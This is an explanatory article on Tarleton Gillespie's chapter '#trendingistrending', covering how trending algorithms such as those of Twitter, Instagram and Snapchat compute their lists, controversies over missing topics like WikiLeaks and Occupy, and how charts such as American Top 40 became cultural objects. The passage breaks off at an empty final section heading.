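# Tarleton Gillespie's "#trendingistrending" (2016) on how algorithms become culture

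## What the chapter asks and where it came from

A trending list is a website's short list of what is unusually popular there at the moment, such as phrases, videos, or searches. A trending algorithm picks the entries. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie wrote about these lists in a book chapter, *#Trendingistrending: When Algorithms Become Culture* (2016). Much of the research at the time asked how algorithms change culture, for instance by pushing some news stories up and others out of sight. Gillespie also asked whether algorithms become part of culture themselves. Users talk about trending lists, try to get onto them, and complain when a topic they care about does not appear, much as music fans used to argue about the pop charts. He concluded that the lists and the algorithms behind them have become part of culture.

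Gillespie earned his doctorate in communication at the University of California, San Diego, and then joined the faculty of Cornell University. Microsoft Research's profile *Tarleton Gillespie* lists him as a senior principal researcher at its New England laboratory. He belongs to the laboratory's Social Media Collective, a team of sociologists, anthropologists and communication scholars, and remains an affiliated professor at Cornell. Microsoft owns Bing, one of the search engines whose lists of popular queries he discusses in the chapter.

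### From a conference talk to a book

The chapter began as a talk that Gillespie gave on 1 May 2014 at MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing, while he was an associate professor at Cornell and a visiting researcher at Microsoft. In June 2014 he gave the closing keynote at "Algorithmic Cultures", a conference that Robert Seyfert and Jonathan Roberge organised at the University of Konstanz in Germany. Other speakers there discussed online advertising, restaurant reviews, drones and automated share trading. According to a report by H-Soz-Kult, a German online forum for historians, the critical part of Gillespie's keynote argued that people read more meaning into algorithms than the programmers intended, credit them with too much explanatory power, and are tempted to recast social problems as computing problems. Other speakers had raised this complaint repeatedly during the conference, according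 to the same report.

The conference's two organisers, Seyfert and Roberge, turned it into a book, *Algorithmic Cultures* (2016). Gillespie's chapter is the third of nine. Seyfert was then a postdoctoral fellow at Konstanz. Roberge, a sociologist at the Institut National de la Recherche Scientifique in Quebec, held a Canada Research Chair in digital culture. They used the plural "cultures" to stress how many areas of life algorithms had entered and how many disciplines had begun to study them.

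Gillespie shared a draft in February 2016 in a Social Media Collective blog post, *#trendingistrending*, and asked readers for suggestions while he could still make changes. Routledge published the collection later that year. Universität Konstanz announced it on 26 September in *New release* (2016) but dated the book 2017, so citations may give either year. Moritz Plewa's German translation, Gillespie's *#trendingistrending* (2017), appeared on pages 75 to 106 of *Algorithmuskulturen*, published by transcript in Bielefeld. The translation is free to read under an open licence.

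### What "algorithm" means

To an engineer, an algorithm is just a series of steps that turns data into a wanted result. The wider public tends to use the word for something vast and impenetrable. In *Algorithm*, a short essay for a collection of digital keywords, Gillespie (2014) explains this difference by going through what engineers do before and after they write those steps.

A company that wants its search engine to return the most relevant pages can't compute relevance directly, so its designers choose a measurable substitute, such as the likelihood that a user clicks on one of the first five results. This formal version of the problem is the model. The algorithm, in the strict sense, is the set of steps then used to calculate the answer efficiently. Several algorithms may serve one model equally well. For example, bubble sort and shell sort both put a list of words into alphabetical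 order, and engineers choose between them for reasons like speed and memory use.

Anyone can check whether a list is in alphabetical order, but most of the systems that worry sociologists have no certifiably correct answer. Their designers therefore train them on examples that people have already judged, such as photographs with and without a human face, then adjust many small weights and thresholds until the results seem good enough. The company then runs the system through an application on its servers.

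For Gillespie, socially important values mostly enter outside the algorithm's step-by-step procedure, through the choice of goal, the proxy used to measure it, the training examples and the thresholds. A political inquiry into sorting, for example, should ask why a list is to be alphabetical as well as how bubble sort differs from shell sort.

In everyday speech, though, "the algorithm" covers all of this together, and often the company too. Gillespie sees some value in this shorthand. It lets a journalist challenge "Facebook's algorithm" without knowing where the model ends and the training data begin, and the possessive makes clear whom to hold responsible. But it also suggests one object where there are usually many tools, sometimes different ones for different users, and it hides the people who build and adjust them. Companies find the word useful too, because it sounds impartial and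 lets a spokesperson blame the algorithm for an embarrassing result as if the company had played no part in it.

### Popular with "us", relevant to "you"

Social media platforms hold far more material than anyone could browse, so they have to help users find things in it. They also have a commercial reason to do this well, since people who keep finding things stay longer, see more advertisements and leave more data behind. In *#trendingistrending*, Gillespie sorts most of these navigation aids into two types: search, which matches a user's query with the available content, and recommendation, which matches the user with other users and offers what they liked. He acknowledges that many services combine the two and that he separates them only for analysis.

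Search and recommendation pick out what may be relevant to "you", while a trending algorithm identifies what is popular with "us". A keen cyclist who searches for brake repair gets videos about brakes. A recommendation system may offer her a film about a mountain tour because other cyclists enjoyed it. A trending list may show her tonight's football final, even if she has never watched a match, because many people around her are suddenly talking about it. It is often unclear who belongs to this "us".

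The contrast mattered to Gillespie because research on search engines and personalised news had led scholars to fear that tailoring everything to the individual would break up shared experience and, with it, the public. Trending lists seemed to have the opposite effect. They draw people's attention to common topics and offer chance discoveries that personalised news might have filtered out, although they favour some publics over others.

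Present-day services still separate trending content from personal recommendations. YouTube shows the same trending charts to all viewers in a country, which is why people sometimes find videos there in a language other than the one their browser uses. In July 2025, however, it closed the single Trending page it had run for about a decade and kept only charts for particular categories, such as music videos and film trailers. Goncalves and Ng, in *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022-2025)*, see the closure as part of a broader shift towards personalisation. They say that users increasingly preferred endless personal feeds to a fixed list and suggest, more tentatively, that hyper-personalisation was also more profitable for the platform. In 2016 Gillespie described trending as less central than search and recommendation but increasingly common and growing in cultural importance. On YouTube,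 at least, it has since lost ground to personalised feeds.

### The mistake Gillespie wants to avoid

The title of the book *Algorithmic Cultures* seems to raise the question of how the arrival of algorithms has changed culture. Gillespie opens his chapter by explaining why he distrusts that question. He writes that social scientists had turned to algorithms as the hidden core of complicated information systems, where they thought the secret values must lie. In their enthusiasm, they had begun to reify the algorithm, treating it as one self-contained thing acting on the world. He says he may have done this himself.

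A researcher who has reified the algorithm needs something for it to act on, so she assumes a culture that was stable and untouched before it arrived. She then looks for the algorithm's effects on that culture, and usually finds troubling ones. Gillespie allows that this kind of inquiry can turn up interesting things, but he objects that its assumptions about both the algorithm and the culture are false. The algorithm is a shifting arrangement of software, data and people, as he had shown in the keyword essay. The culture was never untouched, because record charts and audience ratings had been influencing what people heard and watched long before social media existed. He also thinks the mistake is an old one, since sociologists of technology had struggled with it for decades in their work on other machines.

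It is harder to say how much of the research deserves this criticism, because Gillespie attributes the error to much of the work on algorithms without giving an example of a study that commits it throughout. The passage is probably best read as a warning about a habit of thought, which a careful study of effects could avoid.

The same habit supports two opposite stories about culture, and Gillespie rejects both. One is a cautionary tale in which the machinery of production and distribution does something, usually bad, to audiences. Applied to a trending list, the tale would be roughly that the platform promotes trivia, which crowds out serious subjects. The other is a reassuring fable in which the same machinery merely gives audiences what they really want. On that account, a trending list full of trivia shows only that people like trivia.

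Following the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, Gillespie holds that production and audiences shape culture together, so an account based on only one of them is incomplete. The two correspond, but not exactly. People who make songs, films or news reports anticipate what others may value in them and consider how the work will reach an audience. The audience then meets the work among many others and judges it partly by its place among them. A band may record a three-minute single because radio stations play singles of that length, but it doesn't follow that radio created the listeners' taste or that the listeners asked for three minutes.

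A simple story of cause and effect also fails because people who take part in culture think about it. They wonder what enjoying a certain programme reveals about them, and some writers and artists treat whatever is popular as a clue to the society that made it so. Gillespie gives the example of newspaper readers, who argue about a front-page story but sometimes also about whether it belongs on the front page. By putting it there, the editors have claimed that it is important, and readers can dispute that claim. They may go on to ask how newspapers choose their stories and which institutional pressures shape the choice. People ask similar questions about a hit song or a successful film, such as why it is popular, how it got that way, whether the industry is serving its audience well, whether culture should be popular or enlightening, and what the hit is crowding out.

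Gillespie treats algorithms like a newspaper's front page. An algorithm that selects songs or news both distributes them and values them, because selection implies that they deserve attention. The code may be secret, but people can see the results and argue about them as they argue about an editor's decisions. *#Trendingistrending* therefore argues that scholars should ask "not just how algorithms shape culture, but how they become culture."

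The words "not just" matter because Gillespie gives one section of the chapter to the possible effects of trending algorithms, though he ends its heading with a question mark. In the conclusion he suggests that how algorithms shape culture may be the wrong question, then softens this to say it is wrong only when researchers ask it alone. The softer version fits the chapter better, since he relies on claims about effects himself.

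A sceptic could still object that saying algorithms become culture reifies them again. The keyword essay offers an answer. When users complain about "the algorithm", they are already treating the software, the data and the company as one thing. A scholar can study that idea, and what people do with it, without sharing it. But this defence works only if the scholar distinguishes the users' idea of the algorithm from the system itself, and the phrase "how they become culture" makes the two easy to confuse.

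### Earlier essays and admitted gaps

The chapter builds on two of Gillespie's earlier essays. In "Can an Algorithm be Wrong?" (2012), he started from the accusation that Twitter was keeping the Occupy Wall Street protests off its trending list, and argued that any such list depends on choices about what counts as a trend and what kind of public to look for. In "The Relevance of Algorithms" (2014), he gave sociologists an early account of the assumptions about popularity, relevance and value behind search engines and social media. He also introduced the idea of "calculated publics", the groups that an algorithm implies when it presents results as what "people like you" or a whole city care about. When he posted the draft of the chapter in 2016, he described it as an extension of that idea.

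In the same post for the Social Media Collective, Gillespie listed places where he thought he had not done the subject justice. He thought he should have said more about financial metrics such as credit ratings, another case in which institutions have reason to present a measurement back to people as a meaningful claim. He had also come late to an article by the media scholar Jeremy Morris on "infomediaries", organisations that monitor and mediate how people use digital culture, and he thought it could have informed the argument more. He added that he had wanted to say a dozen other things in an essay that was already a little overstuffed. In the published chapter he quotes Morris's definition and credits him with connecting recommendation systems to the older work of critics and other tastemakers, but he does not discuss credit ratings. He comes closest to finance near the end, where he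 remarks that stock traders also find meaning in the algorithms they use, or feel used by them.

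## What a trending list measures

Gillespie discusses three choices that designers have to make before a platform can publish a trending list: whose activity to count, which period to look at and what to treat as a single topic. Different choices produce different lists from the same activity. Reddit, for example, has separate rankings for new, rising, controversial and top posts.

### Who, when and what

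The designers of a trending list may count everyone on the platform or only users in one country or city. Twitter labelled its lists by place, but some other platforms did not. Designers can also give popular accounts extra weight, or check whether a topic has spread beyond a single group of users who already follow one another.

Platforms also have to choose a period, such as the last minute, hour or day, and a baseline for judging whether a topic's popularity in that period is unusual. They might compare the number of posts now with the number at the same hour a week earlier. Gillespie points out that a topic with one mention last week and two this week has doubled, though hardly anyone would call that a surge. He also notes that the title of a newly announced film has no earlier count to compare with.

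Trending algorithms mostly, but not entirely, ignore what a topic is about. Designers have to leave out words that are always common, such as "today", and then decide what to do if use of one suddenly rises far above normal. People might be talking about the television programme called "Today", in which case "#today" and "#todayshow" should perhaps be grouped together. Twitter also tried to keep obscenities and hate speech off its list, however popular they were.

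Gillespie sums up by saying that trending algorithms tend to combine a very broad "who" with a very narrow "when" and not much "what". That is, they cover very many people over a short time, with little regard to subject. The first two parts describe Twitter's list well. The third needs qualifying, because an algorithm that ignores what words mean is still very sensitive to which words people use.

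"Sundays" trended on Twitter in early December 2010. The blogger Angus Johnston suggested on Student Activism (2010) that unconnected people were using the word about meetings, shop opening hours and lazy mornings, and that the algorithm had therefore picked up a common word rather than a topic. A few days later, on the anniversary of John Lennon's murder, the misspelling "Lenon" trended but "Lennon" did not. People mention Lennon on ordinary days too, so the correct spelling had a high baseline.

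### A worked example

This table uses invented numbers to compare three ways of ranking the same three topics. In the last column, "ln" is the natural logarithm, which is zero at 1 and grows slowly above that.

| Topic | Mentions now | Mentions expected | Now ÷ expected | Now × ln(now/expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.39 |
| B | 15,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 6,082 |
| C | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.0 | 0 |

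A list based on volume would put C first, although nothing unusual has happened to it. A list based on the ratio would put A first because of one extra mention. The score in the last column puts B first. It is a topic's volume multiplied by the logarithm of its ratio, so a topic needs both high volume and a high ratio to score well.

Instagram's engineers published almost the same formula in 2015, in an explanation that Gillespie recommends for technical detail. Their score is P × ln(P/P′), where P is the probability of observing a hashtag now and P′ is the probability they expect from its history. Because the score uses probabilities instead of raw counts, a busy evening across the whole site doesn't make every hashtag look like a trend. If total activity is the same in both periods, the formula ranks A, B and C as the table does.

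The score depends heavily on how the engineers choose P′. They tried the same hour in the previous week, regression models and neural networks, but found that simply using the highest probability from the past week worked well. Their example of a tag that shouldn't trend is #love, which people added to more than 100,000 posts a day. If it got 110,000 today against an average of 100,000, the table's formula would give it a score of about 10,484, well above B's. But if #love had reached 112,000 on one day in the past week, using that maximum as the baseline would make the score negative.

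Instagram also deals with Gillespie's puzzle about one mention and two, by setting every hashtag's expected count to at least three posts an hour. If the table's figures were hourly, A's expected count would rise from 1 to 3 and its score would fall to about −0.81, below C's. The engineers chose three partly because most hashtags never exceed it, so the system could drop those counters and save more than 90% of the memory. A choice made partly to save memory therefore helps determine which small topics have a chance of trending.

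Two later steps move the list further from a plain measurement of the present. People like to look at pictures of an event for a few hours after it ends, so the system keeps each hashtag's peak score and halves it every two hours. After two hours, B would still have 3,041 points from its peak even if everyone had stopped using it. The system also groups hashtags that belong to the same event by checking whether people use them on the same posts, whether their spellings are close, and whether their captions cover similar subjects. The last test can link #gocavs and #gowarriors, the tags of opposing basketball fans. Instagram therefore does a good deal of work to decide "what" is trending, even though the system doesn't rank subjects by importance.

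### How far the category stretches

Gillespie uses "trending algorithm" broadly to mean any quick, calculated view of what "we" are watching or discussing, such as the *New York Times*'s list of its most-emailed articles. Amazon's sales ranks, search autocomplete and year-end search reports fit this definition less easily.

An Amazon sales rank depends on Amazon's choices as well as on purchases. The company chooses the period and the product categories, and it shows shoppers the result as a reason to consider a popular product. It also decides which products can have a rank, as many authors discovered in April 2009 when their books lost theirs. The books that lost their ranks included *Unfriendly Fire*, a study of military policy, but not *American Psycho*, a novel about a sadistic murderer. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon de-ranks so-called adult books, including National Book Award winner*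 (2009) pointed out that without a rank, *Unfriendly Fire* could not appear on Amazon's bestseller lists however many copies it sold.

Amazon had told Mark Probst, who wrote a young adult story with gay characters, that it excluded "adult" material from some searches and bestseller lists. After protests, the company blamed a "ham-fisted cataloging error" and denied targeting gay themes, according to AFP's *Amazon blames 'ham-fisted' error for book brouhaha* (2009). Amazon said the error affected 57,310 books, in categories that included health and reproductive medicine. Gillespie's chapter suggests a narrower range, mentioning only gay and lesbian fiction.

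The search consultant Avi Rappoport inferred in Information Today's *Amazonfail* (2009) that marking a whole category as adult automatically removed every book in it from the rankings and the main search results. She also described the novelist Francine Saint Marie, whose lesbian romances had no ranks in the Kindle store even though they were selling. A month before the scandal, Saint Marie deleted them and republished them as romance novels without the old tags. Within a day they had ranks, and some reached the bestseller lists. Gillespie later told the radio reporter Sydell (2011) that Amazon's bestseller list was "a curated list". The incident, which became known as Amazonfail, supports his decision to include sales ranks. The hashtag #AmazonFail also went to the top of Twitter's trending list, as Striphas recounts in *Algorithmic Culture* (2015).

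Autocomplete is a weaker case. Google offers it mainly to save typing, and the suggestions depend on the letters a user has already entered. But they also draw on earlier searches, so people can read them as a rough guide to what others look for, as UN Women did in a campaign against sexism.

Year-end reports cover a much longer period than daily trending lists. For its top ten of 2010, Twitter analysed 25 billion tweets and merged related terms. Justin Bieber came eighth, although the company had changed its algorithm that May after his name kept appearing on the daily list.

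In each case, a platform counts what its own users do, chooses what to leave out, and presents the result as a picture of the public. These shared features are enough to support Gillespie's argument that people read such results as statements about themselves. But the lists vary too much to support general claims about how their algorithms work. A book can stay at the top of a sales ranking for months without any surge in sales, so his points about novelty and brief spikes apply mainly to lists like Twitter's.

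### WikiLeaks and "novelty over popularity"

Twitter published little about its algorithm until users accused it of censorship. In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began releasing secret American diplomatic cables, but its name stayed off the trending list even though many people were tweeting it. Johnston compared "Wikileaks" with "Sundays" in an earlier post on Student Activism (2010). On 5 December "Sundays" had been trending for more than twelve hours with a tiny fraction of the traffic of "Wikileaks". "Wikileaks" had last trended in August, and its traffic had since peaked at four times the August level.

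Josh Elman, who worked on trends at Twitter, replied in the comments. He explained that the system modeled how often people normally used a term at different hours and on different days, then looked for terms currently well above that level. Discussion of WikiLeaks was heavy but fairly constant, so no single hour stood out. The number of different people and different tweets also mattered.

Twitter then denied any blocking in a statement that gave much the same explanation. It said popular terms could miss the list if conversation about them was not speeding up enough compared with an average day. IT Pro's *Twitter defends WikiLeaks trending absence* quoted Carolyn Penner, the company's head of communications, as saying that Twitter favours "novelty over popularity".

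There is a good reason not to rank topics by volume alone. Gaffney (2010), in *#WikiLeaks & Twitter Trending Topics*, collected tweets over about a day and found 103,515 containing "wikileaks" and 110,045 containing "lol". A list based only on volume would show "lol" every day. The WikiLeaks tweets came from 64,892 users, so they did not look like spam from a few accounts. The newer tag #cablegate had far less traffic but did trend, probably because it had less history. Gaffney did not think Twitter had blacklisted WikiLeaks. He thought the better question was whether users wanted an algorithm that left out a story of that size.

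### The missing Occupy hashtag

The dispute returned in autumn 2011 with Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement against economic inequality that began in New York. #OccupyWallStreet trended in Vancouver, Portland and San Francisco but not in New York, and #OccupyBoston trended in several American cities but not in Boston, according to Nieman Lab's *Why hasn't #OccupyWallStreet trended in New York?* (2011). Some supporters again suspected censorship, which Twitter denied. In his 2012 essay, Gillespie pointed out that anyone who thinks only censorship could explain a missing tag must believe the list is otherwise an accurate measure of public discussion.

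Gilad Lotan, head of research at the company SocialFlow, compared the volume of Occupy terms with when and where they had trended. He found that the conversation had grown steadily, which made it less likely to trend because the level of traffic that the algorithm treated as normal rose too. Joke hashtags that appeared suddenly and soon faded trended more easily. Supporters had also split their conversation between many hashtags. The Next Web's *Over 100K different hashtags used to discuss Occupy Wall Street on Twitter* (2011) reported that Twitter had counted more than 100,000 about the movement.

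Events in November fitted Lotan's explanation. When police cleared the protesters' camp in Zuccotti Park, "Zucotti Park" (misspelled) and "The NYPD" trended, but #occupywallstreet still did not, according to Nieman Lab's *In which Occupy Wall Street (though not #occupywallstreet) finally trends on Twitter* (2011).

Other evidence suggested different causes. On the day Steve Jobs died, Johnston noted on Student Activism (2011), #OccupyWallStreet had about a sixtieth of the traffic of Jobs's name, so perhaps the tag was less popular than its supporters believed. Six days later, the phrase "Occupy Boston" trended worldwide while #OccupyBoston, with three times as much traffic, did not. In another post (2011), Johnston guessed that committed supporters were using the hashtag and a more varied crowd was using the plain phrase. The Conversation's *Did Twitter censor Occupy Wall Street?* presented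 data that seemed to contradict Twitter's explanation. #October had trended although it was hardly new, and #occupywallstreet had risen more steeply than another tag that trended for most of a day.

Gillespie listed seven possible reasons why the tag was missing. The table's right-hand column adds what an outsider would have needed to test each one.

| Possible reason | Information needed to test it |
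|---|---|
| Twitter is deliberately censoring the tag | Twitter's internal records |
| The tag is less popular than people think | A complete count of tweets |
| It is very popular, but steadily so | The baseline Twitter uses for it |
| It is surging, but not in a way the algorithm is designed to detect | The unpublished criteria, such as the definition of a cluster |
| It is surging, but less than some pop-culture topic | The scores of all the competing topics |
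| Pop-culture topics that people have gamed onto the list are crowding it out | Which topics owe their place to coordination |
| It has not trended because it has not trended, and so misses the attention that the list brings | How much traffic a place on the list would have added |

Outsiders had almost none of this information. Services such as Trendistic could count public tweets, but they could not see private ones or tell how Twitter defined a cluster. Twitter had reason to keep its exact criteria secret, because spammers and marketers would have used them to get onto the list. A tag could also fail to trend for several reasons at once. For example, a tag with a high baseline might still have trended in a week without a celebrity wedding.

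It isn't always clear what counts as censorship. Johnston doubted that Twitter had singled out WikiLeaks, but thought it had deliberately built an algorithm that kept long-running political stories off the list. Gillespie also saw the design as political. Twitter gave more weight to terms that spread across several clusters of users. It could instead have favoured topics that one cluster discussed intensely, which would have helped Occupy and shown other users what a small, committed group cared about. He compared the first approach with Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a common public debate, and the second with the political theory of Chantal Mouffe, who puts conflict between groups at the centre of democracy.

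Gillespie concluded that trending algorithms "produce not barometric readings but hieroglyphs." A barometer measures air pressure, which exists whether or not anyone measures it, and a second barometer can check the first. Nobody could check Twitter's list this way, because a "trend" was whatever met Twitter's criteria. Yet the list looked like a plain sign of what the public was thinking. In the later chapter, he adds that trends, unlike subscriber counts, aren't even presented as verifiable facts.

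Publishing the method helps readers interpret a trending list only in part, though the comparison with hieroglyphs may suggest that it would be enough. Anyone who reads Instagram's explanation can see why #love rarely trends. But they can't tell from the formula whether a jump above last week's maximum is a good measure of what people care about.

### Language models and the question of "what"

Platforms can now use language models for some of the judgements that Gillespie described as rough guesswork. *LLM-Enhanced Topical Trend Detection at Snapchat* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for short videos, which may have no useful hashtag. Smaller models turn each video into text by tagging what the images show, transcribing the speech and reading any words on the screen. A language model then combines this text with the user's caption and writes a few short phrases that name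 the topics.

Snapchat still uses ordinary formulas for "who" and "when". The system counts how many different users post about a topic and ignores topics with too few. It leaves out views, because Snapchat's own ranking affects what people see. It then divides the current number of users by an average of recent peaks, and repeats this over several lengths of time. It combines the results with a weighted harmonic mean, an average that a single low value pulls down sharply. With equal weights, a topic with ratios of 3 and 1 has an ordinary average of 2 but a harmonic mean of 1.5, so it would fall short of the 1.8 Snapchat requires.

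Language models then assess what every candidate topic means. They remove topics that are too general, such as "funny videos", and would presumably have removed "Sundays" as well. They merge "World Cup" and "World Cup 2026 qualifiers" into "World Cup 2026", and remove topics that may break company policy. Gillespie's description of an algorithm that takes little account of content therefore no longer fits this system. A mistake at the policy stage could make a topic disappear, much as Amazon's "adult" label made books disappear.

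Human reviewers checked 1,278 of the trends detected between July and December 2025 and judged 92.8% to be meaningful emerging topics. Snapchat uses the trends to rank videos and suggest searches. In controlled tests, views of stories in its Spotlight video feed rose 0.86% in the United States, and the share of searches that users abandoned fell 1.28%. Zhao and colleagues do not report recall, the share of all real trends that the system finds, because nobody has a complete list of real trends to compare with. Recall would measure the kind of error that the WikiLeaks and Occupy supporters complained about, where a topic that should have been on the list was missing.

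## How a measure of popularity becomes a cultural object

Gillespie's main argument does not depend on how well a trending list measures popularity. A list can be crude or even wrong, and people may still care what is on it. He doesn't number his steps in *#Trendingistrending*, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People pay attention to signs of a work's value, such as a place on the front page or in the charts, as well as to the work itself.
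2. Trending lists are signs of this kind, and platforms publish them as claims about what "we" care about.
3. People interpret these claims, celebrate them and dispute them.
4. The algorithm, through the list it produces, is therefore a cultural object too, and a study of its effects alone will miss this.

A cultural object here is anything people give a shared meaning to, talk about and judge. Gillespie's recurring example is the news channel CNN discussing what is trending on Twitter. CNN uses the list as a measure of popularity and, by discussing it on air, also treats the list itself as worth knowing. One viewer may see the list as a sign of changing tastes, and another as proof that the culture has gone mad.

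Most of Gillespie's evidence supports the claim that people care about trending lists. Extending that claim to the algorithms behind the lists is harder to defend. He approaches both the lists and the algorithms through the history of the mass media, which measured popularity long before Twitter.

### From tastemakers to infomediaries

Books, films and records cost a lot to make and relatively little to distribute, so the companies that make them have always needed to guess what a fickle public will want. At first they relied on people with a reputation for knowing, such as disc jockeys, book reviewers and film critics. Gillespie traces the platforms' use of the word "trends" to this tradition, which includes magazines that tracked fashions and DJs who spotted new genres.

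Companies decided this guesswork was too risky and began to measure popularity. Some early radio stations judged a programme's popularity by the weight of its fan mail. Over the following decades, the media industries collected circulation figures, box-office takings and broadcast ratings. Advertisers pushed for better numbers because they were buying audiences and wanted to know what they were getting. Firms such as Nielsen made a business of gathering and selling audience data.

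At the same time, the public was becoming interested in numbers about itself, and Gallup's political polls and Kinsey's surveys of sexual behaviour fed a fascination with what was typical. Data & Society's *When Algorithms Become Culture*, the abstract of a talk by Gillespie, places trending in this line of polls, ratings and market research, and describes the techniques as new but the instinct as old. Counting never entirely replaced the tastemakers, because sales figures show what has already become popular, while companies also want to catch a trend before it peaks.

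Digital distribution let companies record far more of what audiences did. In Gillespie's account, the organisations that do this, Jeremy Morris's "infomediaries", have taken over both the critic's job of shaping taste and the ratings firm's job of describing the audience. He sees trending lists as the small part of this work that users can see. Platforms analyse their users mainly for themselves and for advertisers, and users seldom see the results, but a trending list is a simple by-product that platforms can show them directly.

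Media companies had started sharing popularity figures with their audiences much earlier. In the second half of the twentieth century, studios advertised films as number one at the box office, and newspapers reported each week's winners much as they reported elections. *Rolling Stone* and *Entertainment Weekly* printed rankings and sales figures alongside their reviews. Being a fan increasingly meant knowing how much a film had earned in its first weekend.

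### American Top 40

Gillespie's fullest example is *American Top 40*, a weekly radio countdown that Casey Kasem first presented on 4 July 1970. The show took its rankings from *Billboard*, a trade magazine founded in 1894 to cover outdoor advertising and amusements. *Billboard* added charts for sheet music in the 1910s and for jukebox songs in the 1930s. The Hot 100, which Kasem used, began in August 1958 with Ricky Nelson's "Poor Little Fool" at number one, according to WWNO's *How The Hot 100 Became America's Hit Barometer* (2013). Individuals could subscribe, but the publishers meant the magazine for musicians and advertising people.

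Others had turned such data into a programme before Kasem. From 1935, studio singers on *Your Hit Parade* performed the songs supposedly most popular across the country. The sponsor, American Tobacco, worked out the ranking itself by questioning listeners, jukebox operators and sheet-music sellers. Weisbard recounts in *Top 40 Democracy*, a history of radio formats, that the show's conductor called it "music for advertising's sake" in 1941.

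*American Top 40* seemed unlikely to succeed at first, because FM radio was growing quickly and the Top 40 format was in decline. Only seven stations carried the first broadcast, but by the early 1980s more than 500 American stations carried the show, according to Michigan Public's *50 Years Ago, Casey Kasem Began Counting Down The Hits* (2020). Gillespie gives a peak of more than 1,000 stations in over 50 countries.

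Kasem made a table of sales and airplay interesting by giving each song a story. In NHPR's *For Casey Kasem, A Long-Distance Dedication* (2014), the writer Kevin Smokler remembers that these stories made songs something to discuss whether or not he liked them. As a boy he filled legal pads with how many places each song had fallen that week, and he memorised that "Uptown Girl" had reached number three. He was collecting chart positions as well as songs, and Gillespie's argument depends on people paying this kind of attention to charts. Kasem also read out listeners' letters, including one from a soldier stationed overseas who asked for a Journey song because his wife had copied out the lyrics by hand and posted them to him.

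Kasem often reminded his listeners that they were part of a national audience. On the first programme he promised the biggest songs "from the Atlantic to the Pacific, from Canada to Mexico". The Toledo Blade's *From coast to coast Kasem delivered more than music* (2014) recalls his line about "hits from coast to coast". The show's logo was red, white and blue with stars. Kasem welcomed each new station by city and state, and regularly mentioned that American forces radio carried the show. He did not explain how *Billboard* arrived at its figures, and listeners could enjoy the countdown without knowing. Gillespie concludes that the programme was a performance of America as well as a list of songs. Smokler's memories support this. Alone in his bedroom, he imagined other children "all over America" who cared about music as much as he did.

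A few years later, Smokler's best friend told him that Kasem was for losers, and Smokler hid the legal pads in a closet. Critics also disagreed about Kasem, and his death in June 2014 revived the debate. Grantland, a sports and culture site, described his countdowns as news from a simpler, less fragmented "alternate America". The Christian Science Monitor's *Post-Casey Kasem, what is 'Top 40' music, exactly?* said the show had been a reliable guide to mass taste for many years.

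The critic Scott Timberg disagreed in *Salon*, under a headline describing the show's popularity as "artificial" and not democracy. He compared the show's influence with Ronald Reagan's economic revolution. The conservative site NewsBusters replied in *Salon: Was 'American Top 40' Harmless Entertainment or Supply-Side Propaganda?* (2014) that Kasem had been a staunch liberal. Timberg disagreed less with Kasem than with his admirers. In a blog post, *"American Top 40," Poptimism and Winner-Take-All* (2014), he called the show a lot of fun and complained that people were enlisting its dead host in a dispute he had never taken part in.

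Gillespie lists some of the disputes over the countdown, including whether it united listeners around music they already shared or reflected a radio format that was too narrow to begin with, and whether it gave new artists a chance or pushed hip-hop, metal and country to the margins. Weisbard's history suggests why such questions are hard to settle. Todd Storz, who devised the Top 40 format, got the idea from watching people in an Omaha bar play the same few jukebox songs again and again. He and his successors said they just played what the public chose, while their critics said they were pandering. Weisbard thinks Top 40 spread a kind of cultural democracy but kept it within commercial limits. Sales and airplay figures can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether these are the right things to measure.

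### Calculated publics

Gillespie uses the term "calculated public" for the group that such a measurement implies. A search ranking implies one too, because it relies on unidentified people who linked to the top page or clicked on it. A film recommendation based on "people like you" implies that such a group exists and that you belong to it, although you know the group only through the films. A trending list identifies its group explicitly, because it is presented to users as what their city or country is talking about.

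The critic Raymond Williams held that masses exist only as a way of looking at other people. Gillespie takes a similar view of charts and trending lists. Their publishers claim to describe a public and its tastes, but he thinks it more accurate to say that they create a temporary public by claiming that its members share a preference. Platforms rarely specify who belongs to that public, so people can argue about who "we" are.

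UN Women used this in "The Autocomplete Truth", a poster campaign about violence against women developed with the advertising agency Memac Ogilvy & Mather Dubai. The posters showed Google's suggested completions for phrases such as "women shouldn't". Each was labelled in small print as an actual Google search from March 2013.

The posters work only if viewers believe that autocomplete reveals what people really think, or at least what they search for. Gillespie considers the campaign very effective, and it is good evidence that people read such results as statements about the public. It is weaker evidence about the public itself, because a suggestion doesn't show how many people typed a phrase or why. Someone who believes that women shouldn't vote and a student writing an essay against that belief could type the same words. The campaign also chose the opening words of the searches. It didn't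 dispute Google's algorithm, since it needed viewers to trust the suggestions as evidence of sexism. An algorithm can evidently matter in a culture because people trust its results, as well as because they dispute them.

Trust broke down over "Black Twitter", a common name for a large, loosely connected community of Black users. Its topics seldom reached the threshold for the trending list. When they did, some other users reacted with hostility and asked why these topics were there. Gillespie thinks this reaction suggests an assumption about who owns the space, which the topics' appearance on the list had just contradicted. He compares the reaction to the panic when hip-hop began to appear beside white artists in the pop charts.

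*The Politics of Trending* (Kim 2015) describes a similar case. In August 2013 Mikki Kendall started #solidarityisforwhitewomen to criticise the way white feminists treated other women. It trended worldwide, and journalists wrote about it with surprise and sometimes dismay. Birthday hashtags for pop singers also trended, without prompting worried essays. Kim argues that many commentators were more troubled by the visibility of the criticism than by the problem it described.

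Kim also compared the use of several hashtags from 30 January to 1 March 2015. #Ferguson, the tag for protests over a police killing in Missouri, appeared in 112,609 tweets. #WeWantTheCup appeared in only 767, yet the phrase was on Twitter's trending list for the United States on 1 March. Kim knew that Twitter favoured new topics over steady ones, but she objected that a private company had used a secret formula to decide what counted as new and therefore what the public seemed to care about.

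Kim's essay supports Gillespie's claim that people fight over what a trending list implies about the public, but it complicates his hopes for such fights. Gillespie writes that trending results can open up a discussion about who belongs in public space. That discussion can harm the people whose presence is in question. Kim quotes the activist Reina Gossett, who called visibility "a pillar of criminalization" for Black communities. Kim would also prefer scholars to study the communities around hashtags, whether or not the tags trend. She thinks the trending list already gets too much attention, and studying it as a cultural object risks giving it more.

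### Does anyone care about the algorithm itself?

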